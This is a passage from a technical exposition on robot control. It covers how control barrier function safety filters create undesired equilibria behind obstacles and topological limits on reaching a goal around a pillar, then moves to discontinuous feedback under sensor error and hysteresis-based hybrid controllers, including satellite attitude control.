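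To find out which equilibria attract, let φ be the angle around the disc's centre, measured from the northernmost point. On the edge, the filter removes the part of the nominal velocity that points into the disc and leaves the part along the edge, which gives

dφ/dt = sin φ · [2b − (a − b) cos φ].

Near φ = 0 this is approximately (3b − a)φ. A robot slightly to one side of (0, 4.5) slides further away and around the disc if a < 3b, and slides back if a > 3b. The robot always approaches the edge, because dh/dt = −α(h), so (0, 4.5) is a saddle when a < 3b and an attractor when a > 3b.

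For a = 6 and b = 1, there are three undesired equilibria. The point (0, 4.5) attracts nearby trajectories, and the points (1.37, 3.6) and (−1.37, 3.6) are saddles. At both saddles, cos φ = 0.4 and small deviations along the edge grow at a rate of 4.2 per second.

The paths that lead into the saddles form the border of the region of starting points from which the robot gets trapped. If α is steep enough that the filter acts only very close to the disc, the robot follows its nominal path, on which x₁ is proportional to x₂ raised to the power a/b, until it reaches the disc's edge. The last column of the table shows which starting points on the line 5 metres north of the goal are trapped, calculated from this path.

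| a (with b = 1) | Behaviour at (0, 4.5) | Other undesired equilibria | Trapped starts on the line x₂ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | saddle | none | only x₁ = 0 |
| 2 | saddle | none | only x₁ = 0 |
| 4 | attracts | saddles at (±1.12, 4) | x₁ between −2.7 and 2.7 |
| 6 | attracts | saddles at (±1.37, 3.6) | x₁ between −9.9 and 9.9 |

A larger gain a makes the robot correct its sideways error faster, which would be its only effect without the disc. When the disc is in the way, the larger gain also lines the robot up with the goal before the robot has passed the disc, and then keeps it lined up.

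The nominal velocity is −∇V, where V = (ax₁² + bx₂²)/2, so the robot moves downhill on V and, at the disc's edge, slides in whichever direction V decreases. For a = 6, V is about 10.1 at (0, 4.5) and 12.2 at the two saddles. The robot comes to rest at (0, 4.5) because V has a local minimum there among the points on or outside the disc's edge. Topology requires an equilibrium behind the disc, or some other kind of failure, but the gains determine whether that equilibrium is a local minimum or a saddle.

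For a disc of radius r centred a distance d north of the goal, the same calculation gives the threshold a = b(1 + d/r). A larger or closer disc therefore traps the robot at lower gains.

### The origin of the example

These gains and this disc come from Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*. Their controller is a little different from a filter. It has no nominal policy but uses a control Lyapunov function (CLF), which is a function V that is zero at the goal, positive elsewhere, and that some action can always make fall at a prescribed rate. At each state it solves

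minimise |u|² + pw² over u and w, subject to dV/dt ≤ −γ(V) + w and dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where γ sets the desired rate of fall. The variable w allows V to fall too slowly, or even rise, when safety requires it, and the constant p sets the penalty for this. In their simulation, even a robot that starts at (4, 4), well to the side of the disc, fails to reach the goal.

The paper also gives a test for whether an equilibrium attracts, which compares the curvature of V with c times the curvature of h, where ∇V = c∇h. At (0, 4.5), these are 6 and 3 along the edge, so the difference is positive and the point attracts. The printed theorem requires a positive difference in every direction, which fails here because the difference perpendicular to the edge is 1 − 3 = −2. The conclusion is still correct because the proof requires a positive difference only along the edge.

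This type of controller can also bring the system to rest well inside the safe set. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (Tan and Dimarogonas, 2021) shows this with the unstable system dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = x₁ + u and a tilted elliptical safe set whose edge crosses the x₁-axis at ±7. With p = 1, the system settles at x₁ = ±2.7 instead of the goal. Larger values of p bring these equilibria closer to the goal. Values below about 0.15 remove them, but trajectories then end at two equilibria on the edge. Tan and Dimarogonas propose applying a stabilising nominal policy first and using the quadratic program only to correct it. This removes all the undesired equilibria in the interior and one type on the edge, but not the type behind the disc.

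### Counting the equilibria in the plane

Mestres and colleagues prove that for a bounded, connected obstacle in the plane, if every undesired equilibrium is either a saddle or attracting, there is exactly one more saddle than there are attracting equilibria. The disc has a single saddle and no attracting equilibria when a is small, and two saddles and one attracting equilibrium when a is large.

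The count agrees with the Poincaré–Hopf theorem, since the indices of l saddles and l − 1 attracting points sum to −1. If α has a positive slope at zero, no equilibrium repels in every direction, because the system always approaches the edge at a rate equal to that slope.

If the safe set is bounded and has no holes, there are as many saddles as attracting undesired equilibria, and there may be none of either. Mestres and colleagues state this for every bounded, connected safe set, but it fails if the set has holes. In the round room with the pillar, the robot that heads straight for its goal has one saddle, behind the pillar, and no other undesired equilibrium.

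The count also assumes that the equilibria are isolated, which is not always true. Mestres and colleagues construct a planar system with one action and a safe set whose edge has a flat stretch. Every point on that stretch is an undesired equilibrium for every linear policy that stabilises the goal.

### Traps in a convex room

A room without holes has no topological obstruction for the point robot, yet a filter can still trap it there. In an example by Mestres and colleagues, the safe set is a disc of radius √10, about 3.16 metres, centred at (0, 2). The goal is the origin and the nominal velocity is

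(−5x₁ + 8x₂, −2x₁ + 3x₂).

Without the filter, this policy reaches the goal from everywhere in the plane, but often by a detour. From (3, 3), on the edge of the room, its path swings out to nearly 6 metres from the room's centre before returning. The nominal velocity at (3, 3) is (9, 3), which points straight out of the room, so the filter cancels it completely. With the filter, (3, 3) attracts nearby trajectories, and there is a saddle at about (3.16, 2.12). The policy −x would reach the goal from every start in the room without any correction.

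The nominal policy's eigenvalues determine how fast it converges without obstacles, but not whether adding the filter creates an attracting undesired equilibrium. Both eigenvalues are −1 in this example, the same as for −x. Mestres and colleagues prove that, for a fully actuated linear system in the plane with a round obstacle and any two negative eigenvalues, one policy with those eigenvalues has an attracting undesired equilibrium and another has only a saddle. In the earlier example, swapping the gains a = 6 and b = 1 removes the trap without changing the eigenvalues.

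Some combinations of policy and safe set are free of undesired equilibria:

- If the safe set consists of all states with V ≤ c, where V is a Lyapunov function for the nominal policy, the filter never has to act.
- If a linear system in the plane has only one action, and every ray from the goal crosses the edge of the bounded safe set exactly once, no linear stabilising policy produces an undesired equilibrium. The edge must be smooth and h a strict CBF.

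Other obstacle shapes can trap the system under many policies. A peanut-shaped obstacle whose dent faces away from the goal traps the point robot for every pair of positive gains a and b. For one system with a single action, Mestres and colleagues describe a hook-shaped obstacle that produces an attracting equilibrium under every linear stabilising policy, though a nonlinear policy might avoid it.

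### Endless orbits and runaway trajectories

A filtered system can also keep moving without ever reaching the goal. Mestres and colleagues give a three-dimensional example with a ball of radius 1 metre centred 2 metres from the goal. The nominal velocity reduces the robot's distance to the goal along the line through the goal and the ball's centre at a rate of 1 per second, and its distance from that line at a rate of 6 per second. It also turns the robot around the line at 1 radian per second. With the filter added, the system has a closed orbit on the far side of the ball's surface, a circle of radius 0.92 metres that the robot completes every 6.3 seconds.

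This is the disc example with a = 6 and b = 1, scaled down and revolved around its axis. The two saddles become a circle, and the turning motion carries the robot around it, so the circle is an orbit. Like the saddles, the orbit repels nearby paths along the surface of the ball. A robot on one side of the orbit spirals to the point of the ball farthest from the goal and stays there, while a robot on the other side gets around the ball. No choice of h or α removes the orbit, because it lies on the edge of the safe set.

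In the plane, designers can prevent isolated closed orbits by choosing α(h) = λh with a large enough slope λ, provided the unsafe set has finitely many pieces. Every bounded trajectory then converges to an equilibrium.

Adding a safety filter to a controller that reaches its goal can make some trajectories unbounded. For example, suppose a controller sets the acceleration u of a cart with position x₁ and velocity x₂, and the safe states are those with x₂ ≥ x₁ − 1. The goal, at rest at zero, is safe. A cart 2 metres to the right of the goal is safe only if it moves right at 1 metre per second or more, and the required speed rises as it moves. If the cart stays safe, its distance from the point x₁ = 1 grows by a factor of at least 2.7 every second, so it never reaches the goal. The example follows a general construction by Mestres and colleagues, who show that for every linear system with fewer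 actions than state variables, there is a safe half-space containing states from which every safe trajectory is unbounded.

No safe controller can do better from those starting states, so the filter does not cause the problem in this case. The designer has to exclude those states from the safe set. If the boundary of the safe set is bounded, then for any given bounded set of safe starting states, a linear α with a steep enough slope keeps the trajectories bounded.

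### One certificate for safety and convergence

The conflict between policy and filter suggests designing for both goals together. In 2016 Muhammad Romdlony and Bayu Jayawardhana proposed to merge the Lyapunov function and the barrier function into one, a control Lyapunov-barrier function. It is a differentiable function B on the whole state space that meets four conditions:

- B is bounded below and grows without limit far from the goal.
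- B is positive at every unsafe state.
- B is zero or negative at some states, including all safe states sufficiently close to an unsafe one.
- At every safe state except the goal, some action makes B fall.

A controller that always makes B fall would then reach the goal, and it would be safe because the system could never move from B ≤ 0 into the unsafe set. Philipp Braun and Christopher Kellett later pointed out limits on when such a function can exist. Drawing on this and related work, Mestres and Cortés state that no such function exists if the unsafe set has a bounded piece, such as a pillar.

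The loop argument explains why, at least for smooth B. Suppose a point ignores the machine's dynamics and moves straight downhill on B, following dx/dt = −∇B(x). By the fourth condition, ∇B is not zero at any safe state except the goal, so the point can come to rest only there within the safe set. To enter the unsafe set, it would first have to pass through safe states where B ≤ 0, which is impossible because B never rises along its path. It cannot run off to infinity either. The point therefore reaches the goal from every safe start, and the goal is stable because B has its minimum there. This contradicts the loop argument, which shows that no such motion exists around a pillar. The contradiction does not involve the machine's dynamics, so better actuators would not help.

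Mestres and Cortés add that B cannot exist if the safe set is unbounded. If the edge of the safe set is also unbounded, the third condition requires B ≤ 0 at states arbitrarily far away, which the first condition forbids. If the edge is bounded, then in two or more dimensions the unsafe set must be bounded, which is the pillar case again.

The problem remains when the CLF V and the CBF h are separate functions. They are strictly compatible if, at every safe state except the goal, a single action satisfies both of their inequalities with a margin. Suppose V is defined on the whole space. Its gradient vanishes only at the goal, so the maximum of V over the pillar, including its edge, occurs at some point y on the edge. There ∇V and ∇h both point directly out of the pillar, so ∇V = c∇h with c > 0. No action can satisfy both inequalities at y, because decreasing V requires moving into the pillar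 and the strict inequality for h requires moving out of it.

In the disc example with a = 6, V is highest at the two saddles, and the inequalities conflict there and at (0, 4.5), where c = 3. The program that Reis and colleagues studied resolves such conflicts in favour of safety by letting w grow, so the robot stops.

For bounded safe sets, Mestres and Cortés also prove that both kinds of certificate exist if one controller satisfies the CBF inequality with a margin and another stabilises the goal, reaching it from every safe start without leaving the safe set. Without this last requirement, the theorem would cover the room with the pillar, where the law g − x stabilises the goal but drives through the pillar. With only the second controller, they still obtain a pair of certificates that is compatible without a margin.

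The convex room where the filter trapped the robot has a strictly compatible pair, V = |x|² and h = 10 − x₁² − (x₂ − 2)². The action u = −x satisfies both inequalities at every safe state except the goal, so the trap was due to the nominal policy alone.

*On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework* (Reis and Aguiar, 2024) uses a weaker notion of compatibility, which requires only that the controller have no attracting equilibrium except the goal. Saddles are allowed, so this condition can still be met when the obstacle is a pillar. For quadratic functions V and h and certain classes of systems, the paper derives conditions for this property and a method that smoothly reshapes V to satisfy them.

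### Choosing a nominal policy that leaves only saddles

With the policy −x, a good first choice for the point robot, an undesired equilibrium attracts if the obstacle's edge is flatter there than a circle around the goal through the same point. A disc that does not contain the goal is always more sharply curved than this circle, so its only undesired equilibrium is a saddle. A wide obstacle may be flatter than the circle and trap the robot. For example, an ellipse 1 metre thick, with its centre 3 metres from the goal and its broad side facing the goal, traps the robot if it is wider than about 2.6 metres.

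Reis and colleagues let the controller rotate V around the goal whenever the robot approaches a point on the edge where ∇V and ∇h line up. According to their theorem, this leaves no equilibria on the edge, and in their simulations every trajectory reaches the goal. But the rotation angle is a form of continuous memory, so the loop argument still applies. If the program always has a solution and its actions give unique trajectories, the robot must fail in another way from some starting points. Tan and Dimarogonas note that Reis and colleagues assume that a solution exists but do not prove it.

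In April 2026, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, instead trained the nominal policy together with the filter. The method applies to linear systems with a policy u = −Kx. It adjusts the matrix K, the slope of α and the weights G, while h stays fixed. The cost of a trajectory is

|x(T)|² + 0.1 ∫ |x(t)|² dt,

where T is the length of the simulation and the integral runs from 0 to T. A robot that is stuck far from the goal therefore incurs a high cost. Each training step simulates the filtered system from 512 random safe starts and computes how the average cost depends on the parameters. The explicit formula for the filter makes this cheap, because the computer doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem at every time step or differentiate through its solution.

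Training could make the nominal policy itself unstable. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues express stability as inequalities on the parameters and use an update rule that never violates them. They prove that if the first policy stabilises the goal, so does every later one, even if training stops early or the estimated gradients are inaccurate.

They tested the method on the point robot in three settings:

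| Setting | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a disc | two undesired equilibria, one of which attracts | none seen |
| Outside a round obstacle | one attracting equilibrium | apparently a single unstable one |
| Five elliptical obstacles in a box | three attracting and one unstable | only unstable ones |

The planar count implies that, before training, the second setting had two saddles in addition to the attracting equilibrium. After training, every simulated trajectory reached the goal in all three settings. An unstable equilibrium remains behind the round obstacle, which is the best result that topology allows.

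For the five ellipses, Chen and colleagues combined all the barrier functions into one,

h = −(1/β) log(e^(−βh₁) + … + e^(−βh_M)), with β = 5.

This function is never larger than the smallest of h₁, …, h_M and at most (log M)/β below it. The filter then needs only one constraint, but the safe set is slightly smaller.

Chen and colleagues use simulated trajectories to infer which equilibria remain after training, and do not prove that the attracting ones are gone. If none of the random starts leads to a small trap, the trap adds nothing to the estimated cost, so removing it would not lower that estimate. For a point robot and a known obstacle, a designer can check for traps after training by finding every point on the obstacle's edge where the nominal velocity points straight into the obstacle, then testing whether the robot slides towards that point or away from it.

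## Does a controller that jumps solve the problem?

A continuous law leaves at least a line of failing starts behind the pillar, whatever its gains or training. The simplest remedy is to let the law jump on that line. A robot behind the pillar then goes left if it is on or north of the line, and right if it is south of it.

Let r be the robot's distance from the centre of the room and θ its angle around the pillar, measured anticlockwise from the goal, with −π < θ ≤ π. One such law is

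dr/dt = −(r − 3), dθ/dt = −1/3 if θ > 0, 0 if θ = 0, and 1/3 if θ < 0.

On the circle of radius 3, the robot moves around the pillar at 1 metre per second. It reaches the ray from the pillar through the goal within 9.4 seconds, then moves along that ray toward the goal. With a perfect sensor, it succeeds from every safe start. The loop argument does not apply because the jump breaks the loop.

### What a trajectory means when the law jumps

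Under the usual definition, a trajectory may not exist from a point where the velocity jumps. Sontag gives the example of a point on a line with velocity −1 for x ≥ 0 and 1 for x < 0. No trajectory starts at x = 0. The point cannot rest there because its velocity is −1, and it cannot move left because the velocity for x < 0 points right.

Filippov's rule avoids this by averaging nearby velocities. If F(x) is the closed-loop velocity, the velocities the rule permits at x are

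⋂_{δ>0} ⋂_{|N|=0} conv F(B(x, δ) \ N),

where B(x, δ) is the ball of radius δ around x, N is any set of zero volume, and conv denotes all weighted averages, together with their limits. In other words, we collect the velocities near x, ignore any that occur only on a set of zero volume, average them in every possible way, and let the ball shrink. In Sontag's example, the permitted velocities at 0 are all those from −1 to 1, so the point can rest there.

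The robot's control law has two jumps, which have different effects under Filippov's rule. On the ray through the goal, the velocities on both sides point towards the ray, so the robot stays on it and slides to the goal. On the line behind the pillar, they point away, so the robot may go left, go right, or stay on the line for any length of time. If it never leaves, it ends up at (−3, 0). Asymptotic stability under Filippov's rule requires every permitted trajectory to converge to the goal, so the law fails. Changing the command on the line makes no difference, because the line has zero volume and the rule ignores such sets.

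Ceragioli (1999), in *Discontinuous Ordinary Differential Equations and Stabilization*, finds the same problem in a published control law for the system dz/dt = z²u, whose state moves along circles through the origin. The law moves the state toward the origin along the shorter arc. Every trajectory that satisfies the equation at almost every instant reaches the origin, but under Filippov's rule the point opposite the origin on each circle is an equilibrium.

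The other common definition, sample-and-hold, describes what a digital controller does. The controller measures the state at times t₀, t₁, t₂ and so on, computes the action k(x(tᵢ)), and holds it until the next measurement. The action is constant between measurements, so jumps in k do not prevent a trajectory from existing. *Discontinuous Dynamical Systems* notes that such trajectories exist whenever the velocity f(x, u) is continuous in x for each fixed u.

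### The theorem of 1997

In 1997 Clarke, Ledyaev, Sontag and Subbotin proved that a system has a stabilising feedback law, possibly discontinuous, in the sample-and-hold sense if and only if it is asymptotically controllable. Asymptotic controllability means that from every start, some choice of actions over time brings the state to the goal, and that starts near the goal need only small excursions and bounded actions.

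The parking robot and the nonholonomic integrator satisfy this condition, although no continuous law based on the current state stabilises them even locally. The original theorem covers systems on ordinary n-dimensional space. *Global Stabilization for Systems Evolving on Manifolds* extends it to general smooth state spaces, such as a floor with a pillar removed.

A controller is "stabilising" here if, for any starting distance K and any tolerance ε, there is a time δ such that measuring the state at least every δ seconds lets the controller bring every start within K of the goal to within ε of it, and keep it there. A smaller tolerance generally requires faster sampling, because near the goal the state can overshoot even in a short time between measurements. Far from the goal, fast sampling may also be needed to keep the state from moving too far away between measurements.

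The proof uses a control Lyapunov function V that may have creases. For the point robot, V could be the length of the shortest path to the goal. At (−3, 0) the paths on either side of the pillar are both 6.34 metres long, and V has a crease along the whole line behind the pillar. Since V may not have a gradient everywhere, the proof replaces it with

V_α(x) = min over y of [V(y) + |y − x|²/(2α²)],

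which is close to V for small α and has a gradient at almost every state. The law picks an action that makes V_α fall as fast as possible, and where two directions are equally good it picks either.

The theorem assumes exact measurements at the sampling times. Sontag gives a version that allows errors no larger than a constant κ times the shortest interval between measurements. In each interval, V_α decreases by an amount proportional to the interval's length. A measurement error can cancel some of this decrease, so although the controller must sample fast enough to be accurate, each interval must be long enough for the decrease to outweigh the error.

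### How a small sensor error defeats the jump

Suppose the robot is 5 millimetres north of the line behind the pillar, on the circle of radius 3, and its sensor can be wrong by up to 1 centimetre. If the sensor places it 5 millimetres south of the line, the law sends it right, across the line. The robot moves 1 centimetre before the next measurement, 10 milliseconds later, and ends up 5 millimetres south. If that measurement places it 5 millimetres north, it returns to where it started. Errors like these can keep it in front of the pillar forever.

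The robot fails because it keeps switching between the two paths around the pillar, not because any single decision is bad. From 5 millimetres north of the line, the path on the wrong side is only about 3 millimetres longer than the other.

In general, let e be the largest sensor error, s the robot's sideways speed and T the sampling interval. An error can reverse the decision only while the robot is within e of the line. If sT is greater than 2e, one step carries the robot out of this strip whichever way it goes, and every later decision keeps it on the same side. If sT is less than 2e, a robot that starts sT/2 from the line can step back and forth across it indefinitely. The condition for escape is therefore

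T > 2e/s.

This is Sontag's bound for the example, with κ = s/2. A faster robot can sample more often, and a better sensor helps in proportion to its accuracy.

Long intervals also allow larger sideways errors. Near the ray through the goal, a wrong reading can send the robot away from the ray for one interval, so its sideways error can reach e + sT. The following table uses e = 1 centimetre and s = 1 metre per second.

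| Sampling interval | Sideways step | Near the line behind the pillar | Largest sideways error at the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 0.1 cm | errors can hold the robot | 1.1 cm |
| 10 ms | 1 cm | errors can hold the robot | 2 cm |
| 25 ms | 2.5 cm | leaves the strip in one step | 3.5 cm |
| 100 ms | 10 cm | leaves the strip in one step | 11 cm |

A designer could reduce the errors in the last column by making the robot slow down near the goal.

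A robot that cannot stop may crash instead. Suppose it starts at (−4, 0) and drives east at 1 metre per second, while steering left or right at 1 metre per second depending on which side of the line it is on. With a perfect sensor, it passes the pillar with 1.8 metres to spare. With sensor errors of 1 centimetre and a measurement every 10 milliseconds, it can zigzag along the line and hit the pillar after about 3 seconds. If the robot can brake, a CBF filter would prevent the crash, but the robot would get stuck in front of the pillar. Very slow sampling is also dangerous, because with a measurement every 5 seconds, the robot would reach the wall of the room before it could correct its course.

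Sanfelice, Messina and colleagues prove in *Robust hybrid controllers for continuous-time systems with applications to obstacle avoidance* that every memoryless law has this weakness, wherever its designer draws the dividing line. Suppose some starting points lead to the left of an obstacle and the others to the right. However small the error bound, errors within it can keep the robot near the border between these two groups, at least until it leaves a given region around the obstacle. If every path that stays in that region ends in a crash, the robot crashes.

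The theorem has a simple geometric explanation. While the error is constant, the measured position moves exactly as an error-free robot would, and the true position follows a shifted copy of that path. Suppose the error places the measured position on the right side of the border while the robot is on the left. The measured position stays on the right because the law takes robots there around the right of the obstacle. As long as the robot is on the left, the border runs between its true and measured positions, so its distance from the border is at most the size of the error. When the robot crosses the border, the error flips, and the same reasoning applies with the sides exchanged.

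The theorem also covers a choice between two goals, such as two charging points. With a perfect sensor, a robot that always heads for the nearer charger reaches one from every start, but small sensor errors can keep it midway between them.

These are worst cases. A constant error only moves the dividing line, and random errors rarely do much harm. If each reading has an independent error, equally likely to take any value up to 1 centimetre, a robot that measures every millisecond leaves the strip in less than a tenth of a second on average. Sanfelice and colleagues held a simulated vehicle in front of an obstacle by using a controller to generate noise that would keep it there. But a guarantee that relies only on the size of the error must also cover such noise.

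The jump does help against disturbances to the motion itself. Under the continuous law dθ/dt = −sin θ, a disturbance of 1 centimetre per second that always pushes the robot towards the line can stop it from leaving if it starts within 1 centimetre of the line. Under the jumping law, the robot leaves the line at 1 metre per second, so the same disturbance barely slows it. Sontag notes that the laws from the 1997 theorem tolerate small actuator errors without modification.

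### Why averaging brings the obstruction back

Coron, Praly and Teel (1995), in *Feedback Stabilization of Nonlinear Systems*, report a result that gives Filippov's rule a physical meaning, so it is more than a mathematical convention that a designer could reject. If the velocity f(x, u) is locally Lipschitz in x, then for every Filippov trajectory over a finite time and every ε > 0, there are sensor errors no larger than ε under which the machine stays within ε of that trajectory. If a robot rests at (−3, 0) under Filippov's rule, small sensor errors can therefore hold a real robot close to that point.

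A control law that tolerates small errors must succeed for all Filippov trajectories, so the topological limits apply again. Jongeneel and colleagues use a theorem by Christopher Mayhew and Andrew Teel, which states that if a target is asymptotically stable under Filippov's rule, it has a smooth Lyapunov function V on its whole basin. A point that moves straight downhill on V would then reach the target from every start in the basin, as with the combined function B for safety and convergence. The basin of a single goal therefore cannot surround a pillar, by the loop argument.

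Suppose we smooth the law by replacing the robot's command near the line with its average over all positions up to 10 centimetres to either side. At a distance y north of the line, the robot now moves north at y/0.1 metres per second. The new law is continuous there, but its sideways speed is zero on the line, and the saddle at (−3, 0) has returned.

Similar theorems extend Brockett's condition to laws that jump. In 1994 Eugene Ryan proved that the condition still holds for a class of discontinuous laws if trajectories follow Filippov's rule and every convex set of actions produces a convex set of velocities. In the same year, Jean-Michel Coron and Lionel Rosier proved that if a discontinuous law stabilises a system under Filippov's rule, and its actions shrink to zero near the goal, then the system also has a continuous stabilising law that varies periodically with time. If the action enters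 the equations linearly, the system also has a continuous stabilising law that does not depend on time.

When the action enters the dynamics linearly, the average of two actions produces the average of their velocities, so a smoothed control law can command that velocity directly. Otherwise, there may be no single action that produces the average velocity. A machine can still approximate it by alternating rapidly between the two actions, but this requires a clock.

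The nonholonomic integrator has no stabilising law under Filippov's rule. This does not contradict the 1997 theorem, which uses sample-and-hold trajectories and measurements whose errors are small compared with the sampling interval. Jongeneel and colleagues warn that jumps typically do not overcome topological obstructions robustly, citing Ryan's theorem and a 2002 paper by Ceragioli.

The same reasoning applies to strict safety. Suppose a control law that jumps, defined on and just outside the camera robot's safe set with the corners rounded off, made every averaged velocity point inward along the edge. Because the robot's actions enter its equations linearly, smoothing the law over a short enough distance would give a continuous law whose velocities also pointed inward. No such continuous law exists when there is at least one obstacle on the floor, so a controller that jumps cannot make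 the set robustly safe either.

### Which jumps are harmless

A jump in the controller is harmless if the actions on both sides of it lower the same smooth measure of progress, V. Sontag reports a theorem he proved with Yuri Ledyaev that makes this idea precise. A system has a feedback law that tolerates small measurement errors, however fast the controller samples, if and only if it has a continuously differentiable control Lyapunov function V. If the gradient of V varies continuously, an action that lowers V at the measured state also lowers it at the nearby true state. Where V has a crease, its gradient jumps, so an action that lowers V on one side may raise it on the other.

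Sontag's example is a system with three state variables and three actions:

dx₁/dt = u₂u₃, dx₂/dt = u₁u₃, dx₃/dt = u₁u₂.

No continuous law stabilises the origin, because the system fails Brockett's condition. For example, it cannot produce the velocity (0, ε, ε). The first component, u₂u₃, is zero only if u₂ or u₃ is zero, and then one of the other two components is zero as well. But the machine can move along any one axis by setting one action to zero, so a law that always reduces the largest coordinate brings the state closer to the origin. The law jumps where two coordinates are equally large, but the controller can reduce either one there, so a small sensor error can change the choice without undoing any progress.

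Jumps at the goal can also be harmless. Ceragioli discusses the system dx/dt = x + u|x| on a line. A stabilising law needs u < −1 to the right of the origin and u > 1 to the left, so it cannot be continuous. Setting u = −2 on the right and u = 2 on the left gives dx/dt = −x. The action jumps at the origin, but the velocity stays continuous because |x| is zero there. Coron and Rosier's theorem doesn't apply, since the action stays large near the goal.

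The jump in Mestres and Cortés's example, where the safe actions form two separate pieces, is harmless for the same reason as the jump in Sontag's system. The jump at the centre of the unit disc is harmless because all nearby states move towards the centre.

Sensor errors can hold the robot at a jump even if trajectories would otherwise never run into one. Rifford (2002) constructs stabilising laws whose jumps repel trajectories, so the action varies continuously along every path after the start. The line behind the pillar repels the robot in this way. With a perfect sensor, the robot never chatters, and it meets the jump only if it starts there. But sensor errors can hold it at the line because the line repels it towards a different route on each side.

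Sontag's remedy is to hold each action for a minimum time, until the robot is far enough from the line for the next reading to be reliable. The controller must then store its last decision and when it made it, so it no longer reacts only to the current state. Sanfelice and colleagues achieve the same effect with hysteresis, in which the controller keeps its chosen route until the other one is clearly better.

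## Can switching with memory reach the goal from every safe start?

A robot with a small memory can reach the goal from every safe start in the room with the pillar, even if its sensor makes small errors. The memory holds a mode, such as "pass left" or "pass right". For each mode, the designer supplies a continuous law and a region of the floor. The robot follows its current mode's law until it leaves that mode's region, then changes mode. Where the regions overlap, it keeps its current mode.

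This is hysteresis, which also stops a thermostat from turning the heating on and off every few seconds. A hybrid controller combines continuous control laws with a memory that changes in jumps.

### Two modes for one pillar

As before, r is the robot's distance from the centre of the room and θ its angle around the pillar. Both modes keep the safe radial motion dr/dt = −(r − 3), and the angle obeys

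dθ/dt = −θ/3 if |θ| ≤ 1 radian, and otherwise −1/3 if θ > 0 and 1/3 if θ < 0.

The modes differ only in how they measure the angle. A robot directly behind the pillar is at 180° in the left mode and at −180° in the right mode, so the same formula sends it in opposite directions.

| Mode | Angles in its region | Route from behind the pillar | Switches mode at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −90° to 186° | clockwise, past the north side | 186° to 270° |
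| Right | −186° to 90° | anticlockwise, past the south side | 90° to 174° |

Each region is the ring of floor with a wedge cut out. It has no hole, because we can shrink it to the goal by moving every angle towards 0 and every distance towards 3. The regions overlap in a 12-degree wedge behind the pillar and in the eastern half of the room, where the two laws are identical.

In either mode, the size of θ never increases, so a robot in its mode's region stays there and reaches the goal. A robot that starts outside its mode's region immediately switches to the other mode, whose region contains it. The robot therefore reaches the goal from every safe start with at most one switch, whichever mode it starts in. From directly behind the pillar, it comes within 10 centimetres of the goal in about 17 seconds.

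### How much sensor error the overlap tolerates

Without memory, a sensor error of 1 centimetre could hold the robot behind the pillar. With memory, a robot in the left mode changes its route only if its measured angle exceeds 186°, which on the circle of radius 3 is 31 centimetres from the line behind the pillar.

The robot can switch back and forth without moving only if it is close enough to both switching wedges for an error to place it in either. The wedges are closest together at the pillar. A robot touching the pillar from behind is 10.5 centimetres from each wedge, and from any other position behind the pillar at least one wedge is farther away than that. If the error is always below 10 centimetres, no position allows both switches.

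After a switch, the robot also moves away from the wedge that would switch it back. The error can tilt its commanded velocity by at most 6 degrees. At the pillar's edge, where the robot moves outward at 2 metres per second, this tilt changes its sideways speed by at most about 0.2 metres per second, which is less than the 0.33 the law commands. The robot therefore still switches at most once.

In general, the overlap must be wider than twice the largest error, since the error can be in either direction. A wider overlap tolerates larger errors but allows longer detours. For example, a robot at 185° in the left mode goes around the north side, although the southern route is about half a metre shorter.

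### Why this does not contradict the topology

If all the imaginary robots in the loop argument start in the left mode, those between 186° and 270° immediately switch to the right mode. Neighbours on either side of the 186° line then leave in opposite directions, so the loop opens there, and its two ends travel around opposite sides of the pillar to the goal. Continuous memory can't open the loop this way, because neighbours that start with the same memory stay close together.

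A memoryless law that jumps also opens the loop, but always at the same line, so an error near that line can change the robot's route in either direction. With two modes, the loop opens at 186° if the robots start in the left mode and at 174° if they start in the right mode. An error near 186° can switch a robot into the right mode, but the robot is then too far from 174° for a similar error to switch it back.

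The hybrid controller is also consistent with the theorem that an attracting set has the same number of pieces and holes as its basin. The state includes the mode, so the target is two separate points, the goal in the left mode and the goal in the right mode. Their basins under the two continuous laws are the two regions, which are separate pieces without holes.

### From obstacle avoidance to satellites

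In a 2006 paper, Sanfelice and colleagues gave explicit controllers for avoiding an obstacle and for choosing between two goals. They credit Christophe Prieur with pioneering the use of hysteresis against measurement noise. Each mode in their design has a potential that falls as the robot approaches its goal. The controller switches when the current mode's potential exceeds the lowest potential of any mode by a fixed factor.

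A robot arm that can deliver to either of two places 2 units apart has a reported noise margin of about 0.12, which is the full distance between the two switching thresholds. An error that can go in either direction is sure to be harmless only if it is smaller than half that distance, about 0.06.

In their obstacle example, a vehicle must pass a small disc on the way to its target. One mode covers the area below the disc and the other covers the area above it. Each mode has a potential that rises without limit at the edge of its area. In one simulation, noise of magnitude 0.08 pushes the vehicle out of the lower mode's area, and the controller switches once to the upper mode and steers the vehicle above the disc.

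Sanfelice and colleagues also cite a 2005 theorem by Prieur, Rafal Goebel and Andrew Teel, which applies to far more than obstacle avoidance. It provides a noise-tolerant hybrid controller for any system, including the parking robot, that bounded actions can bring to its goal in a stable way. However, the construction is not very explicit in general.

Choosing between two goals is also the central problem in controlling a satellite with quaternions, because q and −q describe the same attitude. Mayhew, Sanfelice and Teel, in *Robust Global Asymptotic Attitude Stabilization of a Rigid Body*, solve it with a memory variable h that is either 1 or −1 and determines which of the two quaternions the controller steers towards. If η is the first component of the quaternion, h changes sign when

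hη ≤ −δ, where 0 < δ < 1.

With δ = 0 there is no hysteresis, and noise can keep the satellite turned away from its target. With δ ≥ 1 the controller never switches, so unwinding returns. Between these values, a larger δ tolerates more noise but allows more unwinding. With δ = 0.45, the value used in one simulation, the satellite may turn up to 233 degrees to reach an attitude 127 degrees away in the other direction.

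The simulated satellite starts 180 degrees from its target, and random noise affects its attitude measurements. The same controller with δ = 0 chatters, takes about 5 seconds longer to respond and uses more control energy.

### Synergistic potential functions

These designs led to a general method. The designer chooses several potential functions V₁, …, V_N, each with its minimum at the goal, and the system moves downhill on one of them. Topology forces each function to have other points where its gradient vanishes and the system could stop. The family is synergistic if, at every such point of one function, another function is lower by more than a fixed gap δ. The controller switches to the lowest function whenever

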